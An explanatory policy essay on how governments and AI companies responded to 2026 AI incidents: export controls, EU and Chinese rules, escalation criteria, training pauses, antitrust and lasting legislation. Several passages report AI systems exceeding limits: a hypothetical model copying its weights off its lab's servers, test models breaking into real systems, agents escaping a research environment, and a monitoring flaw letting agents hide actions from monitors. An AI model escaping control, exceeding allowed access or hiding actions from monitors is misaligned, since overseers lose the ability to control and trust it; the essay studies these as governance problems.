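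The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company privately that it now needs a licence. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip exports to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about goods that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

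Nobody had used such an order on a model before, and the legal theory behind it was weak in two places. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. The order also treated typing a question and getting an answer as an export. The Commerce Department had told cloud companies otherwise in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and their lawyers had relied on that guidance.

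The government's best argument is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this argument because people can also work backwards, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on releasing code to foreigners inside the United States still exempt finished programs. The essay describes the law behind economic sanctions as a shakier alternative, because Congress barred the president from using it to restrict "informational materials".

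A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but negotiation ended the suspension. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. On 30 June a third removed Anthropic's licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable returned the next day. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It also offered the government earlier access to important new models, quick notice of serious bypasses and computing power for joint research.

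If Anthropic's tests were right, this was close to a false alarm. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the shutdown hurt the cyber defenders who had been using the models and angered Europeans. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the decision and that none had to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Skipping consultation lets a government act in an afternoon, but leaves nobody to catch its mistakes. Anthropic could comply only because it was still able to turn the models off, so such a letter would have done little about the Saturday copy.

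### Brussels and Beijing

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and request that the provider reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This process is far more orderly than a letter sent on a Friday evening, but it is also likely to be slower.

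The EU AI Act might not cover the escaped model, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer is using for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Commission could argue that a model that has escaped onto European servers is no longer a prototype, but the law was not written with that case in mind. National police and the hosting companies would probably act first.

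Europe, too, sets tight reporting deadlines only for some kinds of harm. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). Under the two-day deadline, Brussels might hear about the Saturday transfer on Monday.

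China would handle an AI emergency through the system it already uses for earthquakes and epidemics. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The national emergency plan of February 2025 added AI security incidents to the dangers officials must watch for. Guidelines from September 2025 apply these four phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

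On paper, that gives China a chain of command that the United States lacks. But the guidelines are only advisory, and Zhang and colleagues say that China's existing measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, while preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. They recommend requiring developers to test for dangerous capabilities and to commit in advance to what they will do if they find any.

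In early 2026, many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Central regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, and the national computer emergency team warned that it might misread an instruction and delete emails or production data. Nobody could recall software that anyone can download, so the regulators restricted some of its users. Governments could do the same with a dangerous open-weight model, but the restrictions would only stop users who obeyed them.

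### When to tell other countries

If the foreign host in the Saturday case is in China, the Chinese government can shut the server down much faster than the US government can. But a US official has to decide to ask China for help, which means admitting that an American laboratory has lost control of its model. An agreed rule for when an incident becomes international would make that decision less political.

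Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for officials to apply in order. Officials first check whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident falls into an excluded area, such as military use. Under the third criterion, an incident automatically goes to international handling at once if it involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, escaped weights, or a developer's loss of control, even if nobody has been harmed. This rule is modelled on the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that countries must report from the first case.

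Incidents that do not meet the third criterion go through the rest. Officials check whether similar incidents share a cause and should count together. They also assess the type of harm, its severity on a five-level scale, whether it is spreading across borders, and whether it will do irreversible damage in other countries. The last criterion covers near misses. Officials escalate an incident if the harm is severe (level four or five) and containing it requires international coordination. If a lesser incident reveals a wider weakness, they issue an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. They discard the other incidents.

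The Saturday case escalates under the third criterion around midday, when the laboratory confirms that the model's weights have left its systems. Gomez and colleagues deliberately left intent out of the criteria because officials can rarely determine it in the first hours, so nobody has to establish first whether the model acted alone or a thief helped it. If the laboratory had blocked the upload halfway, the case would probably be a near miss and lead to an alert. The bypass that led to the June suspension would probably not have escalated either, since it involved none of the automatic triggers and no reported harm.

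The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents, most of them real. Five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were dropped. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear AI role, and less well for slow harms such as the effect of chatbots on users' mental health. Ten is a small sample, and the researchers made the judgements themselves. The bigger difficulty is that officials who decide to escalate may still have no one to call. No AI treaty creates a duty to notify comparable to the one for nuclear accidents, and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 covers only those two countries.

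### How to limit emergency powers

The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns against giving officials too much discretion. Many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but these laws often let a governor declare a disaster over any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. The governor can then suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. A governor could plausibly use such a law to seize a data centre because of a rumour that it was running a dangerous AI system.

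COVID-19 gives the objection some weight. Michigan's governor relied on a 1945 law that allowed her to extend an emergency indefinitely, until the state's supreme court struck it down. Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Cato regrets that these limits came only after governors had used the powers, when opinions had already split along party lines. For AI, it wants states to settle beforehand what evidence allows a declaration, which powers come with it and when it ends. Neither public anxiety nor a laboratory's internal warning that nobody independent has examined should be enough to trigger a declaration.

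The June order would have failed all three tests. It gave no reason, it covered every foreigner in the world, and it applied "until further notice". A time limit is particularly important because emergency powers often outlast the emergency.

Those who want stronger powers can accept most of this, since the obvious way to fix a vague power is to define it precisely. Anthropic said on the day of the order that government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom's administration proposed letting California officials halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift it once the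 danger passed, and that the developer could go to court. The legislature has not passed the proposal. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* counts three such proposals in California and Congress, and asks of each whether anyone knows what evidence would be enough to justify a shutdown and whether anyone has tested one.

Cato's evidence rule is the hardest part to apply. For most of the Saturday, the laboratory's internal warning is the only evidence, and that is when the copy is easiest to contain. A strict rule would keep the government waiting while the model spread. One solution is to require more evidence for more drastic steps. A sworn statement from the laboratory might be enough to freeze a single hosting account for two days, while recalling a model that millions of people use would need an independent test first.

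Even good rules help only if officials have to follow them. Ten days before the June letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers and the government to examine new models together. Commerce used export law instead. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's process. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had still not published its framework for deciding how frontier models reach the market.

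## How AI companies would respond

The developer will have to carry out much of what a government orders after an incident, and private companies hold most of the relevant information, as Chatham House points out. How much a company helps will depend a good deal on whether its model caused the damage.

### The company at fault and its rivals

Suppose the agent behind the four-country blackout ran on one American developer's model. If the developer says so on the first day, it can give the first account and avoid later accusations of a cover-up, but claimants may quote its statements in court. Suspending the model limits further harm but cuts off every other customer. American federal courts generally don't accept a repair after an accident as proof of negligence, so suspension is legally safer than it looks. Cooperating with investigators may lead to gentler treatment, but it means handing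 over internal messages. Calling for new rules shifts attention from what the company did to what the whole industry should do.

The developer can also blame someone else. Anthropic partly did this after reporting on 30 July 2026 that its models had got into three real computer systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it traced the incidents to a mistake in an outside evaluator's test environment and said its own internal security had not contributed. It also admitted in the post that the models had been reckless and that its monitoring had neglected tests run by third parties. Anthropic later conceded that its audits before release had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour.

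A rival of the company responsible has less to explain and may pick up customers, but it also has reason to worry that its own models have the same weakness. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to look for incidents of its own, and Anthropic published what it found nine days after that disclosure. Disclosing second does less harm to a company's reputation, since another company has already had the worst headlines. A rival can cooperate by sharing what it knows about the weakness, or lobby for rules it already meets. It has little reason to stop its own work, because that would give up the advantage it has just gained.

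### Courts, insurers, investors and staff

The threat of lawsuits should make companies more careful, but it weakens as the possible damage grows, because no company can pay out more than it is worth. Anthropic, valued at roughly $1.5 trillion when it listed in November 2026, could pay for the damage from a large blackout, but a small developer could not. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that companies should stay liable for failures of reasonable care even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability is not enough on its own.

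In many industries, insurers inspect their customers' safety because they pay for accidents. AI developers face little of this pressure. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Such exclusions would remove the insurers' reason to inspect the risks behind those claims.

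Investors can encourage or discourage safety measures. Before its listing, Anthropic warned investors that such measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary. Its shares nevertheless rose on the day Amodei publicised a delay to its next model. The rise is weak evidence that investors welcomed the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock the same day.

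Customers mostly want the service to keep working. A hospital that loses access to its model during a suspension will probably look for a second supplier, and it may not care whether the first was negligent or cautious. OpenAI warned users of its Astra model that the new safety checks would sometimes stop legitimate work.

Staff may have more influence, because few people can build these systems and they can easily change employers. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter whose signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask any company to stop. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further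 and called for a coordinated slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei tries to use recruitment to put pressure on rivals. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may give whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear.

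### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work during 2026. Most of the interruptions were to reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Anthropic's latest delay is to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

| Company and reason | What stopped | How long | What happened next |
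|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face attack | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Training continued on a smaller scale under tighter controls |
| OpenAI, same attack and Astra's hacking ability | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The run restarted, but some small experiments were still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI, after a research model reached the internet in September | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October |
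| OpenAI, after poor results in safety tests | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended | OpenAI shelved the release |
| Anthropic, after its July disclosures | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Some weeks | Both had resumed by 31 August, with new rules for testers |
| Anthropic, same disclosures | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Most RL had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still off |
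| Anthropic, no incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November | The company planned to start in January 2027 |

OpenAI said the summer measures, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes. Investigating the attack was cheap by comparison, as experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that it took $4 million to $15 million in compute.

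The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended its September pause after setting teams of agents to break out of its research environment. The agents got out in several ways and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. Reuters reported that month, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

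Anthropic's six-week delay is different because no incident set it off. Amodei says the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment before it began pretraining (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research continues and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work.

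Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can confirm the new one. It also notes that Anthropic had disclosed the delay to prospective investors in October, and that two new models went on sale ten days before the listing. A false statement to investors carries legal penalties, so Anthropic probably did delay something. But Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough, and in every pause in the table, the company made that decision alone.

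Most of these interruptions lasted days or weeks and ended when the company had fixed specific weaknesses. None required a rival to stop too. They are decent evidence that a developer will halt some research after a small incident without being ordered to, but weak evidence that it would keep that research halted for a year while governments negotiated.

### Promises to slow down

In February 2026, months before these pauses, Anthropic revised its safety policy and withdrew its best-known promise, which was to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By November it was delaying a model anyway, even though Amodei says that American frontier companies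 are rarely more than a few months apart.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed the idea within nine hours. Amodei also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed that a general slowdown was needed. ETV Bharat reported that he cited Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns, which suggests he thinks each company can decide for itself when to slow down.

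An outside review by METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

By early December the pledges had become more specific but remained voluntary. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a flexible limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies that signed the White House's accord agreed to hire an external safety auditor by 31 December, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

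### Why pausing together is cheaper, and when it is legal

A company that is three months ahead loses half its lead if it stops for six weeks while its rivals keep working. If they all stop for the same six weeks, their order stays the same, but they all lose some revenue and time, and a company outside the agreement can catch up. Each company in the agreement is also tempted to cheat, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

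Anthropic wrote in June that a pause by one company alone "would change who the front-runner is" without creating a wider process for deciding what to do next. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the 2023 open letter that asked every laboratory to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, and none could be confident that the others would.

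A joint pause by AI companies might be illegal because it would resemble a cartel. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm to competition, but they usually refuse to hear any justification for a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. A promise by rivals not to develop or release products could well count as an agreement to limit output.

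Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed four versions of a pause in *Coordinated Pausing*, and Felstead uses them to show how the legal risk changes:

- **Voluntary pauses.** Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, to stop when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. This is the safest version legally, because there is no agreement.
- **A pact.** Developers agree to stop under certain conditions. This is the riskiest.
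- **A shared auditor.** Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, and all pause if any model fails. This is easier to defend, but one company's failure still restricts another's output.
- **A legal duty.** The law requires developers to test and pause. Antitrust law is then largely beside the point, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy.

Notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pact work, but they would also help a claimant prove that the pact existed. Companies may not be able to defend it on safety grounds, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. A company that lost an antitrust case could owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause.

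American antitrust law leaves companies some room to coordinate a pause. They can jointly ask Congress to impose one, because the law protects joint lobbying even when the resulting statute would restrict competition. The president might also use the Defense Production Act, which gives competitors an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies. That agreement was meant to increase supply, so lawyers would dispute whether the act also covers an agreement to pause.

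### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The companies that ran America's nuclear plants faced a similar problem after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because one company's mistake had hurt them all. That December they set up and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company running a nuclear plant joined. Its first head was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine, and many of its early staff came from the nuclear navy.

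INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks, roughly every two years. The team includes engineers from other companies, who watch operators at work and look for bad habits as well as broken equipment. The chief executive receives a confidential report and a rating from 1 (best) to 5. At an annual meeting, executives saw how each other's plants had scored, so a bad score embarrassed them in front of the people whose opinion they probably valued most.

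Financial pressure added to the embarrassment. The power companies' jointly owned insurer required INPO membership and considered the ratings when setting premiums. Federal law also made every operator contribute if an accident at any plant caused more damage than that plant's own insurance covered, so a careful company could owe a great deal because of a careless one in another state.

The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), sums up the operators' position. The public did not distinguish between good and bad nuclear companies, and another serious accident might have closed the industry, so each company had a selfish reason to help its worst competitor improve.

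Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's directors a harsh assessment of the company's management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO worked partly because everyone knew a regulator with real powers backed it.

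Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much less common during the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much because the regulator tightened its own rules in the same years. However, INPO kept its reports from the public so that plant staff would speak freely, and a public-interest group that sued for copies lost its case in 1992.

After Chernobyl, nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow in 1989, with peer reviews modelled on INPO's. Companies from both sides of the Cold War joined. No world regulator or common insurer backed the association. The Japanese company that ran Fukushima was already a member when the 2011 disaster happened. The association made its reviews more frequent afterwards.

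### Whether AI companies are hostages of each other

AI companies are in a similar position to nuclear operators in some ways. Only a handful are at the frontier, and a catastrophe involving one company's model would make the public suspicious of all of them. They also learn from each other's failures. For example, Anthropic used details OpenAI had published about the Hugging Face attack to build simulated tests for its own models.

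AI companies are much fiercer competitors than power companies were, though. In 1979 most American power companies had a local monopoly, so an engineer visiting another company's plant could not take away its customers. An AI researcher who inspects a rival's training run may learn something worth billions of dollars. Embedded evaluators from independent organisations are a sensible substitute, but they lack one strength of INPO's inspectors, who ran plants themselves and went home with ideas for improving them.

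Rating AI companies would also be difficult. OpenAI proposed tracking how well models predict text as a rough measure of their intelligence, but its chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate this measure differently. Even a reliable figure would measure a model's ability, whereas INPO rated how carefully people ran their plants. An AI equivalent might rate how quickly a company notices an agent leaving its test environment, or how often staff dismiss correct alarms, which Anthropic says its own reviewers sometimes did.

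The conditions that gave nuclear operators reason to act on INPO's criticism are mostly missing in AI. AI developers have no mutual insurer, and no law makes one developer pay for another's accident. The US government showed in June that it could force a company to withdraw a model, but the letter set no standard that other developers could learn from. An American institute would not cover developers in China or anyone running an open-weight model.

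The offshore oil industry is a closer comparison. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a safety institute modelled on the nuclear industry's INPO. It recognised that oil companies compete more directly than nuclear operators and guard their technology, and it warned against putting the institute inside the industry's main lobbying group. The industry put its new safety centre there anyway. AI companies might well do the same unless a mutual insurer or a regulator insists on a more independent body.

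Congress could supply some of the missing pressure by requiring frontier developers to contribute to a common compensation fund, with larger payments from those that failed inspections. Careful companies would then have a reason to complain about careless ones.

### Concern or self-interest

Critics say AI companies ask for regulation because rules that a large company can afford may keep smaller competitors out. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain such rules, an approach known as regulatory capture. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* also reports Semafor editor Reed Albergotti's view that slowing down would help the laboratories financially, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. Investors can see a path to profit more easily if the spending race eases. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposes a slowdown, and he also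 has a financial interest, since fewer new models would mean fewer chip orders.

There is also real evidence of concern. In April, before any of that summer's incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its main RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and temporarily stopped developing most new features. A company interested only in appearances would be unlikely to do this months before telling anyone. In his November essay, Amodei also asked Congress to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for carelessness. Neither measure would obviously protect Anthropic from competition.

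An executive may sincerely fear the technology and also prefer rules that suit his company, so it is more useful to judge each proposal by how much it would burden the company backing it. A high threshold for government intervention, like the one in Anthropic's leaked bill, burdens the company little. Giving evaluators legal protection and full access would burden it much more, as would holding companies liable even when they follow the rules. By this test, Anthropic's lobbying in 2026 was mixed, and its proposals became more demanding after people criticised the leak.

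The economist Alex Tabarrok argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, and that business loses influence when the public starts to care about an issue. The revision of the leaked bill fits his argument. After a major incident, AI companies would probably have less say over the first law than they expect. They would have more influence months later, when officials were writing the thresholds and exemptions and few voters were still paying attention.

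## How temporary measures become lasting rules

Most of the emergency measures of 2026 ended within weeks. The US government lifted its order against Anthropic's models after 18 days, and OpenAI soon restarted its training runs. Neither step created a rule for the next emergency. A legislature or regulator has to adopt one, usually after the danger has passed but while enough people still care to overcome the opposition.

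### Kingdon's streams and Downs's cycle

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon, explains why some ideas suddenly become law after years of neglect. Kingdon drew on 247 interviews about health and transport policy, which he conducted in and around the federal government in the late 1970s. He described three largely independent processes, which he called streams. In the problem stream, officials decide to act on a condition they used to tolerate, prompted by a disaster or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and revise proposals for years, dropping whatever looks unworkable or too expensive. The political stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window opens when a change in the problems or the politics makes it possible to adopt a proposal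 that specialists have already developed.

In the blackout case, the problem is the week without power. The proposal might be a bill on AI agents in power grids that a committee's staff wrote two years earlier. The politics might be a government facing an election in the spring. If any of the three is missing, the window may close with nothing passed. It may also close because ministers believe they have already dealt with the matter.

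Policy proposals often exist before the problems they are later used to address. Kingdon noticed that supporters of urban public transport first presented it as a solution to traffic jams, then to air pollution, and then to the energy crisis. After an AI blackout, legislators could likewise pass a bill that was written to address a different danger.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls. At first only experts worry about it. Then an event alarms the public, and people assume that the government can fix the problem without much sacrifice. Later they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored and another issue takes over. After that the problem gets only occasional attention, but agencies and programmes created during the period of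 enthusiasm usually survive.

Downs thought this happened most easily when few people suffer from a problem and many benefit from its cause. A month after the power came back, most people in the four countries would be fine, and many would be using the same AI model at work.

Neither theory predicts events well. Scholars tend to identify a policy window after a law has passed, and some issues skip Downs's stages or return to an earlier one.

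### How long a window lasts

A rough, illustrative calculation shows why a ready draft can matter more than a bigger shock. Suppose attention jumps to a level A on the day of the incident and then halves every h weeks, so that it is A × 2^(−t/h) after t weeks. Suppose also that a law can pass only while attention is above some level T. Lawmakers then have h × log2(A/T) weeks to pass it, where log2(A/T) is the number of times attention can halve before it falls to T.

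If the incident raises attention to eight times T, it can halve three times before it falls below T. If it halves every six weeks, the window lasts 18 weeks. A draft that needs another 12 weeks of work and debate passes, but one that needs 40 weeks does not.

| Case | Length of the window |
|---|---|
| Attention starts at eight times T and halves every 6 weeks | 18 weeks |
| The shock is twice as large | 24 weeks |
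| Attention halves every 12 weeks instead of 6 | 36 weeks |
| A second shock as large as the first comes after 12 weeks | About 32 weeks |

Doubling the shock keeps the window open only six weeks longer. To keep it open for 40 weeks, the incident would have to raise attention to about 100 times T, nearly 13 times as high as in the first case. Doing 28 weeks of drafting beforehand is far easier. Two incidents 12 weeks apart also keep the window open longer than a single incident twice the size, because the second comes after most of the attention to the first has faded.

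The calculation leaves out most of politics. Attention does not fall this smoothly. T varies with the measure, since a duty to report incidents needs less public pressure than a ban on training, and opponents can raise it by organising. Legislatures take recesses, and people who are paying attention may still disagree about what to do. Congress had already debated the issue for years before the Exxon Valdez spill, but it still took about 17 months after the spill to pass the Oil Pollution Act.

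### Chatham House's four factors

Wilkinson and colleagues looked for reasons why some crises lead to effective rules and others do not. They settled on four factors:

- **Framing.** People have to see the incident as a shared danger that calls for an exceptional response, rather than as one organisation's isolated failure.
- **Legitimate authority.** Somebody has to be able to decide quickly, and others have to accept that they may.
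- **Existing pathways.** Legal mandates, international forums or emergency procedures have to be in place already, because crises speed up their use but rarely create them.
- **Aligned incentives.** Enough of the people who have to live with a new rule must have reason to keep it.

In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, demanding payment to unlock their files and forcing British hospitals to cancel appointments. Britain had recently set up a National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical reputation allowed it to coordinate the response, and the government afterwards centralised its handling of cyber emergencies. Little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. COVID-19 did far more damage, yet governments disputed its origin, politicised the experts and competed for vaccines.

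By these standards, the four-country blackout has some chance of leading to lasting rules. The harm is obvious, it falls on all four countries, and electricity has regulators and engineers whom people trust. The weak point is incentives, because if one of the four is home to the developer, it stands to lose more than its neighbours from limits on the model.

The factors are a sensible checklist, but the evidence for them is thin. Wilkinson and colleagues chose three crises for their variety and worked out afterwards what had mattered. They write that strengthening any one factor will help, but they also attribute the success of the 2008 financial response to its meeting four conditions at once. Their analysis doesn't show which factor a government should choose if it can afford to improve only one.

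### Drafts kept on the shelf

Pathways are the easiest of the four to prepare. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" agreements, which states draft in calm times and adopt when a crisis makes them acceptable. Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, coolants that had replaced ozone-damaging chemicals but are powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft was complete years before enough governments would accept it. Informal talks alongside the official meetings let delegates try out ideas without committing their governments.

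States would settle the core of an AI agreement of this kind in advance, including the main duties, the wording and the general approach to compliance. They would divide the rest into modules, so that negotiators could choose provisions to suit the crisis. After a biological attack, negotiators might use the module on reporting threats, and after a market crash, they might use one on financial regulators. Existing bodies would do as much of the monitoring as possible, and some could prepare without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its present crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI systems.

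The Kigali Amendment supports only part of this plan. No sudden disaster prompted it, and it amended a treaty that had worked for almost thirty years and already had a secretariat and a fund to help poorer countries comply. An AI agreement would start with none of these. Wilkinson and colleagues would leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and how to share the costs, until governments approve the text. That makes a draft easier to write, but it moves the main dispute into the weeks when ministers have the least time for it.

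Some people who work on AI safety want a domestic playbook for the day after an incident. They fear that politicians will otherwise choose whatever sounds tough, such as a law that limits the release of models but lets companies keep training stronger ones in private, where outsiders learn less about them. Others reply that such a law would still slow development, because a company that cannot sell its models attracts less investment. It is much easier to work through this disagreement before an emergency than during one.

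### Haste and the ratchet

A draft prepared in advance also helps officials who want powers they could not get in normal times. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and several of its surveillance provisions were based on requests that Congress had turned down in the 1990s.

The economist Roger Congleton explained in *The Political Economy of Crisis Management* (2004) why laws like this are prone to error. A crisis is a surprise, so existing plans fit it badly, and its urgency leaves little time to make better ones. Voters struggle to check what officials are doing, while interest groups with inside knowledge can steer them. A mistake made in one crisis may cause another. The June order against Anthropic, which covered the company's own foreign staff, may have been an error of this kind.

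Hasty measures can also outlive their purpose. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew like a ratchet, expanding during each world war and the Depression and then shrinking, but never back to where it would otherwise have been. The public got used to the government's new powers, and officials kept them for other uses. In March 1933, for example, President Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 to restrict trade with wartime enemies.

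It is hard to say how much of this growth the crises caused, since governments also expanded in countries that stayed out of the wars. Higgs, a libertarian, saw most of it as a loss. But federal deposit insurance began as a temporary fund in 1934, and few Americans would want to give it up. A temporary duty to report escaped AI models might be equally welcome if it became permanent, but a minister's open-ended power to take over laboratories would be much more worrying.

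### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, but the record is discouraging. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs. The act was due to expire after six months unless renewed, but Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it for a quarter of a century, then replaced it with a permanent law in 2000.

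Sixteen of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and kept extending the other two. One of those two let investigators demand business records. In 2013 the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. When the provision came up for renewal in June 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then passed a law that ended the bulk collection. What was left of the provision expired in March 2020, after the two chambers and President Trump failed to agree on renewing it.

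The expiry date forced a decision in 2015, but only after the public had learned from a leak what was being decided. This is the best argument for a compulsory review. An independent reviewer with access to secret and commercial records could publish findings some months before each vote. Legislators should also vote on each power separately, so that they can renew a useful one without renewing the others.

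Even when a power expires, the activity it allowed may continue. A separate surveillance power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress deadlocked. In their *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Lau, Frame and Lennett expected the agencies to continue the surveillance until March 2027 under certifications they already held.

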